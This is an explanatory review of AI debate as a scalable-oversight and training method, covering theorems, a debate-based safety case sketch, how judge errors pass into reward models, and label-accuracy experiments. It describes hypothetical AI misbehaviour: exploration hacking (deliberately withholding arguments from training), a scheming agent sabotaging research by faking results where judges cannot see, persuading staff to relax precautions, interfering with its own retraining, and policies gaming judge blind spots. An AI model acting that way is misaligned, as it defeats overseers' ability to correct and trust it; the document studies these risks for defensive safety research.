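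The equilibrium result combines these parts. In equilibrium, the proposer commits to a strategy, the estimator responds as well as it can, and neither can gain much by changing. In every such equilibrium, the proposer answers correctly with probability above $1-5\epsilon$ if two assumptions each hold on all but a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, where $d$ is the depth of the debate. The assumptions are that the argument is stable and that the proposer can answer its subclaims. With $\rho = 4$, $d = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if each assumption fails on no more than one question in 25,600, which is a demanding requirement for real questions.

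The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round has to use only a few. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

### From a winning strategy to a trained model

There are two gaps between showing that honesty is a winning strategy in debate and concluding that debate training will produce honest models.

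Even if an honest proposer can win, a dishonest one may win just as often, in which case the reward doesn't favour honesty and training can settle on either. To rule this out, a protocol also needs a critic that beats dishonest proposers. In theory, doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate both have one. The prover-estimator theorem is more useful for training because it covers every approximate equilibrium, so none exists in which the proposer is often wrong. However, the theorem concerns only the correctness of the opening answer, and a proposer could still defend a correct answer with bad arguments.

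The other gap is that training may not reach an equilibrium at all, and the proofs do little to show that it will. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that would build it, but every step uses the true answers, and they state that the procedure cannot be run. Gradient descent on a language model would have to find an equally good estimator without those answers.

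They suggest training the estimator several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always faces a strong opponent. They also suggest using the proposer's average payoff to check whether training has worked, because a proposer that is often wrong averages less than a known threshold. This holds only against a strong estimator, since a weak one could let a proposer that is often wrong get a high payoff. Researchers have since tried to train language models with the protocol.

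### When the verdict trains a different model

In the prover-estimator theorem, the proposer is the model that ends up answering correctly. Its opening answer depends only on the question, so developers could deploy the proposer without the rest of the debate, and the bound would still apply to questions like those in training. This matches the setup in which the policy's answer opens the debate.

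The guarantee is weaker for a policy with its own weights. The 95% in the example is the proportion of questions the proposer gets right after successful training, not the accuracy of a verdict. With the same numbers, an honest proposer is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/256, while the payoff of a single debate can be anywhere between about −1 and 1, so one debate may well favour the wrong side. The proposer can still learn because training averages over many debates, but a preference pair labelled by a single debate would contain all of that noise.

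One could stretch the theorem to cover a separate policy by treating the policy and the debater that defends its answers as one player, with the policy making the opening move and the debater making the others. The limit on what a dishonest proposer can earn then applies to the pair. However, the theorem only guarantees that for each pair, some estimator can enforce this limit. When the policy changes, the old estimator may no longer be good enough, so developers would have to keep training it. If they freeze the debaters, as the separate-policy setup allows, they lose the guarantee after the policy's first update.

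Even perfect verdicts would leave the risk of goal misgeneralisation, which none of these theorems addresses.

### The safety case, claim by claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) outline one for a future system and mark where the evidence is missing. They don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

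Their system is a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre on one question at a time, for example for 12 hours, which would replace one or two weeks of human work. It then returns something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results. The same model plays both debaters in training and later does the research, so the policy and the debaters share weights. The argument has four main claims:

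1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Close to that equilibrium, the model makes mistakes in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit $\varepsilon$.
4. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first claim depends on exploration, because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. Suppose the critic could point out a way to fake experimental data but never does. Papers with faked data keep winning, the critic never earns the reward for exposing them, and both debaters' rewards level off just as they would at a true equilibrium. The critic may have missed the argument by chance, which more sampling might fix. A model may also avoid certain arguments on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce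 them, which is called exploration hacking. Developers therefore need evidence that the model isn't passing up much higher rewards, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get it.

One proposed test is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall, the critic probably wasn't missing a much better attack. But the critic is the same model as the proposer, and a model that held back during the original training could hold back again during the test.

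A commenter on UK AISI's forum version argued that a full solution would be almost as hard as alignment, because it would have to make an AI reveal any secret that people could verify, even a password it would never produce by chance. That seems right for a guarantee that covers every case. The safety case only requires that the model isn't giving up substantial reward, but even that is unsolved for a capable model.

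The second claim is that the game rewards correct answers. Nobody can check this directly on questions that people can't answer, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with a hypothetical process, far too large to run, that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide at the end of every branch. The debate must give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process must be mostly right. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first requirement, which is why they rely on prover-estimator debate. They have no evidence yet for the stability assumption, which here means that slightly perturbed versions of the process would give the same answers.

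The safety case sets no minimum accuracy for verdicts. Buhl and colleagues focus on systematic rather than random errors, as the 2025 plan does, and add that the model simulating the human judges may introduce further systematic errors. On this reasoning, a judge that errs at random on 20% of questions could be acceptable, while one that errs on 1% could be dangerous if debaters can learn to steer every argument towards that 1%. How much systematic error is tolerable remains an open question.

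Some truths are also hard to defend step by step, such as a researcher's sense that a project is promising. Some falsehoods are easy to defend because the judge sees only the end of one branch, so the debater can change the meaning of a word between branches. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this. Another commenter worried that people would face questions in debates unlike any they had considered before, where their judgement is unreliable. A member of the team replied that a protocol could report uncertainty in such cases, but conceded that it wouldn't be competitive if too many important questions were like this.

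For the third claim, developers continue to debate the agent's answers and actions after deployment and retrain it regularly. This is meant to keep training the agent towards correct answers if the questions change or if it only behaved well during its original training. The finished paper must also pass several separate debates. Repetition helps against random mistakes by the judge, but a flawed paper would pass every time if its flaw fell in a blind spot that all the debates share.

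The fourth claim turns an error rate into a statement about harm. Suppose that the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and that 0.1% of them are bad on average, or ten per run. If successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions, because the agent has to fake the data, the code and the text consistently, the run is probably safe. If one is enough, ten per run is far too many. To expect fewer than one bad action per hundred runs, developers would need an error rate below one in a million. With the values of $\rho$ and $d$ used earlier, the prover-estimator theorem could guarantee that rate only if each of its assumptions held on all but about one question in 1.3 billion.

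The safety case tolerates errors only in what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Limiting how often the model errs doesn't restrict which errors it makes. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a scheming model makes its errors exactly where the judge can't see them and where they do the most harm. Retraining corrects the model only after a mistake, so it can't prevent a catastrophe caused by the first one.

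A low average error rate also allows errors to cluster in one run. Over 1,000 runs of 10,000 actions each, an error rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 bad actions, which could all occur in the same run. The argument therefore requires that runs don't coordinate. Resetting the data centre helps, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. In the forum discussion, a member of the team called the fourth claim the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might persuade staff to relax the precautions, or interfere with its own retraining.

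### Which claims survive with a separate policy

The fourth claim carries over unchanged because it depends on the setting and the error rate, not on how the model came to have that error rate.

Only part of the second claim carries over to a separate policy. The policy would get its labels from the same judge, so everything about the judge's systematic errors still applies. But the claim that the debaters rarely give wrong answers has to be replaced by the claim that they produce correct labels for the policy's answers. The policy may write answers that neither debater would have written, including ones that they are bad at defending or attacking.

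Developers could keep the third claim by continuing to run debates on a sample of the policy's answers and retraining it on the verdicts. These debates could run in the background, so users wouldn't have to wait for them. However, Buhl and colleagues have every answer debated, so a sample would be weaker evidence. Debating every answer would give up much of the saving in computing power. The debaters would also need retraining to keep up with the policy.

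The first claim doesn't carry over by itself, because the debaters can be at equilibrium while the policy still gives poor answers. Developers would also have to show that the policy has learned to give answers that earn good verdicts and isn't holding back better ones. They would then need exploration guarantees for both the critic and the policy. Separate weights help here because a policy that holds back doesn't automatically come with a critic that does the same, whereas a single model in both roles could hold back in both.

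A safety case for a separate policy would also need to claim that training the policy on correct labels for the debated answers makes it answer new questions correctly. Buhl and colleagues don't need this claim because their agent is one of the debaters and continues to train on the questions it receives in deployment. The most direct evidence for the claim would come from experiments that train a separate policy on debate verdicts and then test it on new questions with known answers.

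## How verdict errors pass into reward models and policies

In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat systematic errors in the verdicts as much more dangerous than random ones. A short calculation shows why. It applies to any policy rewarded by verdicts on single answers, whether the policy is a separate model or the same one that debates.

### Random errors

Suppose the judge accepts a fraction $T$ of correct answers and a fraction $F$ of wrong ones, and every accepted answer earns a reward of 1. A policy that answers correctly with probability $a$ then earns on average

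$$R(a) = aT + (1-a)F = F + a(T-F)$$

The average reward rises linearly with the policy's accuracy, with slope $T-F$ (Youden's $J$), where $T$ is the fraction of correct answers the judge accepts and $F$ is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. With $T=0.90$ and $F=0.20$, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.62, a gain of 0.07 compared with 0.10 under a perfect judge. Correct answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, so the errors slow learning without changing its direction. If $T$ equals $F$, the verdicts contain no information about correctness, and if $T$ is below $F$, training makes the policy worse.

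All of this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, and that $T$ and $F$ stay constant during training.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same result for GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their simplified model, the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes at the rate

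$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $J$ can change the sign. At 50% accuracy, the judge in the example gives about 70% of the learning speed of a perfect judge. False negatives matter more late in training, when most answers are correct. With them, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time, and without them it falls in proportion to $1/t^2$. Reaching 0.1% wrong answers would then take about ten times as long as reaching 1%, instead of about three times.

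Rad and colleagues tested the prediction without debate, by corrupting the rewards of a small language model learning to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, reports that at $J=0.3$, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. This agrees with Elasky and colleagues' view that false positives do more harm, though the difference is small.

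Other experiments in the survey, also without debate, show how much random noise some models tolerate. One team reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives $J=0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the team reversed 30% of the rewards, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Even slower learning produces a worse model when training is limited. In a different study, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points.

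### A wrong answer that earns more than a correct one

Now suppose that 1% of the wrong answers share a style that the judge accepts 95% of the time. They might cite an invented authority that the critic never thinks to check. The overall acceptance rate for wrong answers becomes

$$F = 0.99 \times 0.20 + 0.01 \times 0.95 = 0.2075$$

If half of the answers are correct, label accuracy is $(0.90+0.80)/2 = 85\%$ without this style and $(0.90+0.7925)/2 \approx 84.6\%$ with it. A developer who checked 2,000 verdicts would be unlikely to notice the difference, because it is only half the standard error of the measurement. Yet a policy that always gives wrong answers in this style gets an average reward of 0.95, while one that is always correct gets 0.90.

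Training may take a long time to reach that point. In a simple mathematical model, the share of each kind of answer grows exponentially at a rate equal to its reward, and the shares are rescaled to add up to one. A policy that starts with 50% accuracy first improves to about 98%, because correct answers quickly displace the ordinary wrong ones. Answers in the favoured style start at 0.5% of the total and gain on the correct ones slowly, because their reward is only 0.05 higher. Accuracy peaks after about 10 units of time and falls back to 50% after about 92, so a developer who stopped near the peak would think the judge was excellent.

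A real policy might also never learn the style. If it samples eight answers per question, only about 4% of the groups contain an answer in that style at the start of training. The risk therefore depends on which wrong answers the policy can learn to produce and how often the judge accepts the most successful of them. That acceptance rate is a better guide to where training can end up than the judge's average accuracy.

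A style of wrong answer earns more reward than correct answers if the judge accepts it at a rate above $T$, the rate at which it accepts correct answers. A style with an 85% acceptance rate wouldn't overtake correct answers in this example, but it would if the judge rejected more of the correct ones. A strict judge with $T=0.60$ and $F=0.02$ rarely accepts wrong answers overall, but a wrong style that it accepts more than 60% of the time still earns more than correct answers. This complicates Google DeepMind's case for a conservative judge. False negatives are fairly harmless if the judge is equally strict with every kind of wrong answer, but much less so if it accepts one kind far more often than the rest.

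Methods for reducing random noise don't solve this problem. Collecting eight votes per debate, as Kenton and colleagues did, makes each reward less variable but leaves the style's average reward at 0.95. Adding different judges may not help much either, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the training for estimated false positive and false negative rates. A simple correction replaces each reward $r$ with $(r-F)/(T-F)$, where $T$ and $F$ are the rates at which correct and ordinary wrong answers are rewarded. With the original rates, correct answers then average 1 and ordinary wrong answers average 0, but answers in the favoured style average 1.07 and so still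 earn more than correct ones.

### What systematic errors did in training runs

The most controlled test used a checking program with deliberate errors and no debate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word.

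When the word that triggered false positives was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but still reasoned mostly correctly. With "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. False positives did far more damage when the behaviour that triggered them interfered with solving the problem.

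The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the true number, and accuracy stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range so that the checker accepted errors on only one side. The checker produced fewer false positives at the start, but the final results were worse, probably because it now rewarded the model for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

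One of their findings counts against the worked example. Triggers that were rare at first and associated with wrong answers tended to become rarer and did no damage. But their checker accepted every correct answer, so a wrong answer with a trigger could receive as much reward as a correct one but never more. If a debate judge rejects some correct answers, a style of wrong answer could receive more reward than correct answers, and rare triggers might not die out.

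Systematic false negatives mostly caused delays. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject every answer in English, one of the two models switched to Chinese, and the other kept its reward by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A policy can adapt to a false negative if some other correct answer still earns the reward. If the judge rejects every answer in a subject area, the policy gets no reward to learn from there.

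Language-model judges have produced similar failures without anyone planting an error. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a good answer. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers. Neither judge had a critic. Almost any critic could point out that an answer is empty, so debate should help most in cases like these. Debate lowers the acceptance rate of a wrong style if the critic finds the flaw and the judge accepts the criticism.

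False positives don't always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which also involved no debate, studied errors that occur without deliberate corruption, caused by incomplete tests for computer programs. It reports that rewards for programs that passed only because of gaps in the tests did not grow during training. But close to half of that undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks, and this did not show in the average results.

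The error rates can also change as the policy improves. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from the strongest. If such a judge accepted 90% of correct answers throughout, $J$ would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. That study compared models without training one, but Google DeepMind's judge lost accuracy during training when critiques had no length limit.

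Occasional access to a perfect checker reduces the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, most runs that would have stalled were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect check on every second step, and even then the model usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Developers who use debate could similarly mix in questions with known answers, but this would depend on the policy not learning to treat the two kinds of question differently.

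### Errors in preference pairs

For preference pairs, let $p$ be the probability that a fully informed labeller would prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $e$ be the probability that the verdict reverses this preference. The label favours $y_1$ if the labeller would prefer it and no reversal occurs, or if the labeller would prefer $y_2$ and the verdict reverses that:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

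With an error rate of $e=0.15$, a 90% preference appears in the labels as 78%. Its margin over 50% shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28, a factor of $1-2e = 0.70$. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two answers' scores falls from 2.20 to 1.27. Even if every informed labeller would choose $y_1$, only 85% of the labels would favour it, so the score difference cannot exceed 1.73.

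The better answer still gets the higher score as long as the verdict error rate $e$ is below one half. DPO trains the policy towards the same score difference, so the policy moves towards the better answer but stops sooner than it would with error-free verdicts.

When errors are systematic, the error rate $e$ varies between pairs. Suppose it is 0.55 in the 1% of pairs where a wrong answer in the favoured style is paired with a correct one, and 0.15 in the rest. Label accuracy again falls only from 85% to 84.6%. But in that 1% of pairs, the wrong answer wins 55% of the verdicts, so both a reward model and a policy trained with DPO learn to rank it slightly above the correct one.

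Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested DPO with unreliable labels and no debate in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. They first trained a language model on example answers written by a smaller model. The larger model then wrote pairs of answers, a second small model picked the better one in each pair, and the larger model was trained on these choices with DPO. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. The supervising models had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the larger models had 7 or 70 billion.

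DPO added little or nothing to the initial training, and sometimes made the model worse. When Ye and colleagues used labels from an answer key on the mathematics task, DPO improved the same starting model, so the poor comparisons were at least a large part of the problem.

The results depended on $\beta$, the constant that limits how far DPO moves the policy. With labels from the answer key, the policy did better under a looser limit. With unreliable labels, a loose limit let the policy learn the labeller's mistakes, and only a strong limit gave any improvement. But a policy that can barely move can't correct many of the errors it learned from the example answers. If debate makes the labels more reliable, developers could loosen the limit and the policy could learn more from each pair.

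Ye and colleagues also found a better use for poor comparisons, which was to edit the example answers:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it hasn't seen.
3. Replace an old answer if the labeller prefers the new one, changing at most 15% of the examples per round.
4. Train the original model from scratch on the edited examples.

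This method worked better than DPO in all four combinations of task and model. It also did better in a test with people, who had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. Debate verdicts could serve the same purpose if debaters argued over the old and new answers. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, so reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might have been less affected by the bad labels.

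### Training a reward model on the verdicts

A reward model's input doesn't include the debate, so at best it can learn the average verdict across answers it cannot distinguish.

Training a reward model on many verdicts is useful when the errors are random. A single debate gives a wrong answer full reward 20% of the time. If the reward model learns from 100 debates about similar wrong answers, it can estimate their acceptance rate as 0.20, with a standard error of 0.04. That rate is far below the 0.90 for correct answers, so the reward model may rank answers more reliably than the individual verdicts did.

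Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give some support for this. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true preferences and had it label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels, then measured how good an answer each one could pick from up to 8,192 candidates. They did not use debate or train a policy.

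The best achievable result grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. This held even when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. But this noise was relatively benign because it mostly reversed the labels of pairs in which the two answers were almost equally good. A debater who has learned to fool the judge can reverse the label even when one answer is much better.

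Averaging verdicts doesn't help with a flaw that the reward model can't detect. Suppose half of the lease answers that cite a clause are wrong because of a schedule elsewhere in the contract, and the reward model can't tell which half. It scores them all 0.55, even though the judge's verdicts averaged 0.70 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Training therefore doesn't reward the policy for checking the schedules.

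The reward model can also introduce a systematic error of its own. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whether or not they cite a clause. Suppose also that 70% of the answers that cite a clause are correct, compared with 40% of those that don't. If the reward model bases its scores only on whether an answer cites a clause, it learns a score of 0.69 for answers that do and 0.48 for those that don't. The policy can then raise its reward by citing a clause in every answer, including the wrong ones.

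An accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly, because accuracy measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score, not how much higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is very slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. For example, a reward model that gives 0.86 to correct answers, 0.84 to plausible wrong ones and 0.10 to nonsense ranks them perfectly, but it provides almost no signal to a policy that never writes nonsense. A less accurate model that separates the plausible answers more widely could train that policy faster.

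The theorem also implies that a reward model can suit one policy but not another. Label accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore an incomplete test of debate verdicts, even when the errors are random, because the labels also have to distinguish between the answers that the policy being trained gives. Razin and colleagues supported their theory with experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but the experiments did not involve debate.

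### Over-optimisation

Reward models can fail even when every label is correct. The classic demonstration, which did not involve debate, is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model with 6 billion parameters defined what counted as a good answer and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers without noise. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models, or used them to pick the best of $N$ answers.

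The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the experiments ($\beta$ is unrelated to the DPO constant). The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

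Gao and colleagues attribute the two parts of the curve to different causes. If the reward model's score is the true score plus random noise, some of the optimisation selects answers that scored high by chance. The policy's true score then rises less than its reward, but under their assumptions it still rises. They think the later decline happens mostly because the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy eventually writes answers that are far too long.

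Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had roughly the same effect as stopping training earlier.

DPO still over-optimises, even though it leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, again without debate. It measured quality by GPT-4's choices between answers, so the evidence is weaker than if the true score had been known.

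The theory by Aouad and colleagues suggests that a developer can safely let the KL divergence from the starting policy grow only with the logarithm of the number of labelled pairs. In their idealised model, a developer must roughly square the number of pairs to double the permitted divergence, and gains about 41% more true reward by doing so. That is a poor return if every pair needs its own debate.

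### A fresh debate for every answer

The alternative to a frozen reward model is to debate every answer the policy writes during training. If the policy develops a new kind of mistake, the critic at least has a chance to find it, whereas a frozen reward model's training data may contain nothing like it.

The number of debates a reward model saves depends on the size of the training run. Each of Egashira and colleagues' small training runs used 500 steps with 256 answers each, or 128,000 answers. Gao and colleagues trained most of their reward models on 90,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on that many comparisons would save few debates in a run of 128,000 answers, which may not justify the extra errors. The saving becomes large when training is much longer or when several policies can learn from the same reward model.

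With fresh debates, the policy can also exploit the judge's weaknesses directly, including rare ones that a reward model might miss. If half of 10,000 debated answers are wrong, only about 50 of the wrong answers use the favoured style from the earlier example, so the reward model may not learn that the judge favours it. A policy trained directly on the judge's verdicts gets the extra reward every time it uses the style successfully.

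A compromise is to train for a while, run new debates on the policy's current answers, and then update the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that splitting the same total training distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with new labels before each round, raises the true score by an additional $\beta d \log k$. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and did not test the formula.

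New labels help because they train the reward model on the answers the policy now writes, but they don't help when the judge repeats its mistake. Once the policy has begun to use the favoured style, a new round of debates produces more examples of it. The judge still accepts 95% of them, so the updated reward model learns the error more reliably than before.

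## Experiments that measure the accuracy of debate labels

The worked examples above used invented acceptance rates, but researchers can measure real ones. They take questions with an answer key, have a strong model answer them, and ask a weaker judge to accept or reject each answer with or without a debate. They then compare the verdicts with the key. None of the experiments described here trained a policy.

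### Two advantages that early experiments gave to debate

*Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. In consultancy, by contrast, judges agreed more often with a stronger consultant and became less accurate as a result, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

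A judge who hasn't read the passage learns new facts from a quotation, as the judge in the lease example does from Schedule C. Elasky and colleagues note in their review of this work that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the advantage therefore came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from helping the judge check an answer.

The comparison also put consultancy at a disadvantage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the consultants in these experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. Debate finished 15.2 points ahead, but about half of that lead exists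 because consultancy made people less accurate, so the lead overstates what debate would add to ordinary AI feedback.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions combining text and images. Carro and colleagues report that, in these tests, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone when nothing was hidden from the judge. More encouragingly, judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues stressed that they had no direct evidence about debate as a training method, and thought it sensible to check the verdicts before training on them. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) have since studied debate's limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

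Elasky and Nakasako published mostly negative first results in February 2026. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges who saw only the answers did at least as well as judges who read debate or consultancy transcripts.

On BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, the judge's false positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% when it saw the program alone. Some of these false positives came from errors in the answer key. Elasky and colleagues later had language models review every task and found problems in 646 of them. One task was to produce a series covering a range of days, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge accepted them, so the verdicts were counted as false positives.

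### The proposer-critic experiment

For their May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues changed the tasks and the protocol. The judge now saw the whole problem and the whole answer, and the proposer only ever defended a solution it had written itself:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic works through the solution and states whether it agrees.
3. Both write two rounds of speeches, without seeing the other's speech from the same round.
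4. A weaker judge accepts or rejects the solution.

One model played both the proposer and the critic, and the answer opened the debate. None of the models were trained for this experiment.

The experiments compared full debate with three ways to get a label that take less compute. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution and no critic replies. In the other two, the judge rules on the solution alone, which is closest to ordinary RLAIF, or on the solution plus the critic's opening assessment. In nearly all comparisons, the judge ruled on the same solutions under every format, so a difference in the verdicts comes from what else the judge read.

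The coding tasks were 976 competition problems from CodeContests+, where a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then produce the exact output for a new grid. Some judges could solve few of these puzzles themselves. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%, while the debater it judged, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%.

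Plain accuracy is a poor score for these verdicts because most of the solutions are correct. If 74% are, a judge that accepts everything is 74% accurate and useless. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1. For each class, correct solutions and wrong ones, let $h$ be the number of solutions the judge rightly put in that class and $e$ the total number of wrong verdicts. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h+e}$$

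and macro-F1 is the average over the two classes. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.85 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.43. The scores below come from the updated account that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
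|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points with the Gemini, Opus and larger Qwen models. It made no detectable difference with gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen models. The experiment was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about three to five points with those models.

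A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments suspected that debate might score higher than consultancy without helping the judge, because macro-F1 favours verdicts that are more evenly split between yes and no, and judges accept more often under consultancy. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the larger Qwen pairing by calculating what judges would score if they guessed at random but accepted as often as the real judges. The gap between debate and consultancy was about one point for the random judges and 14 points for the real ones. Balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions, was also 13 to 14 points higher under debate in all three successful pairings.

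### Which mistakes debate removed

Most of debate's improvement over consultancy came from a drop in false positives, the more harmful error in training. False positives fell by 7.3 points for the larger Qwen judge, 10.0 for the Gemini judge and 9.2 for the Opus judge, while false negatives barely changed.

Those figures are shares of all verdicts, including verdicts on correct solutions. For training, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted is more useful. The published counts imply that the Qwen judge accepted about 61% of wrong solutions with consultancy and 33% with debate. The share fell from 49% to 22% for Gemini and from 70% to 47% for Opus. So even where debate worked, the judges accepted between a fifth and a half of wrong solutions.

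For the Qwen judge, $T$ in the reward calculation stayed at about 0.95 while $F$ fell from 0.61 to 0.33. The slope $T-F$ rose from 0.34 to 0.62, so a policy would gain almost twice as much reward for the same improvement in accuracy, as long as the errors are unrelated to anything the policy can learn to exploit.

The Opus result looks different when the baseline is the solution alone instead of consultancy. When Opus 4.5 judged without seeing any arguments, 21.0% of all its verdicts rejected a correct solution. Adding the critic's opening cut this to 0.8%, but false positives rose slightly, from 16.0% to 19.2%. A developer who already uses an unaided Opus judge would get more accurate labels overall by adding the critic, but wouldn't reward fewer incorrect solutions.

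### A critic worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why the results differed between the pairings. One is that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's agree-or-disagree calls had a macro-F1 of about 0.86, against 0.66 for the judge when it saw only the solution. The critic was less than one point better than the judge in the smaller Qwen pairing, and worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing.

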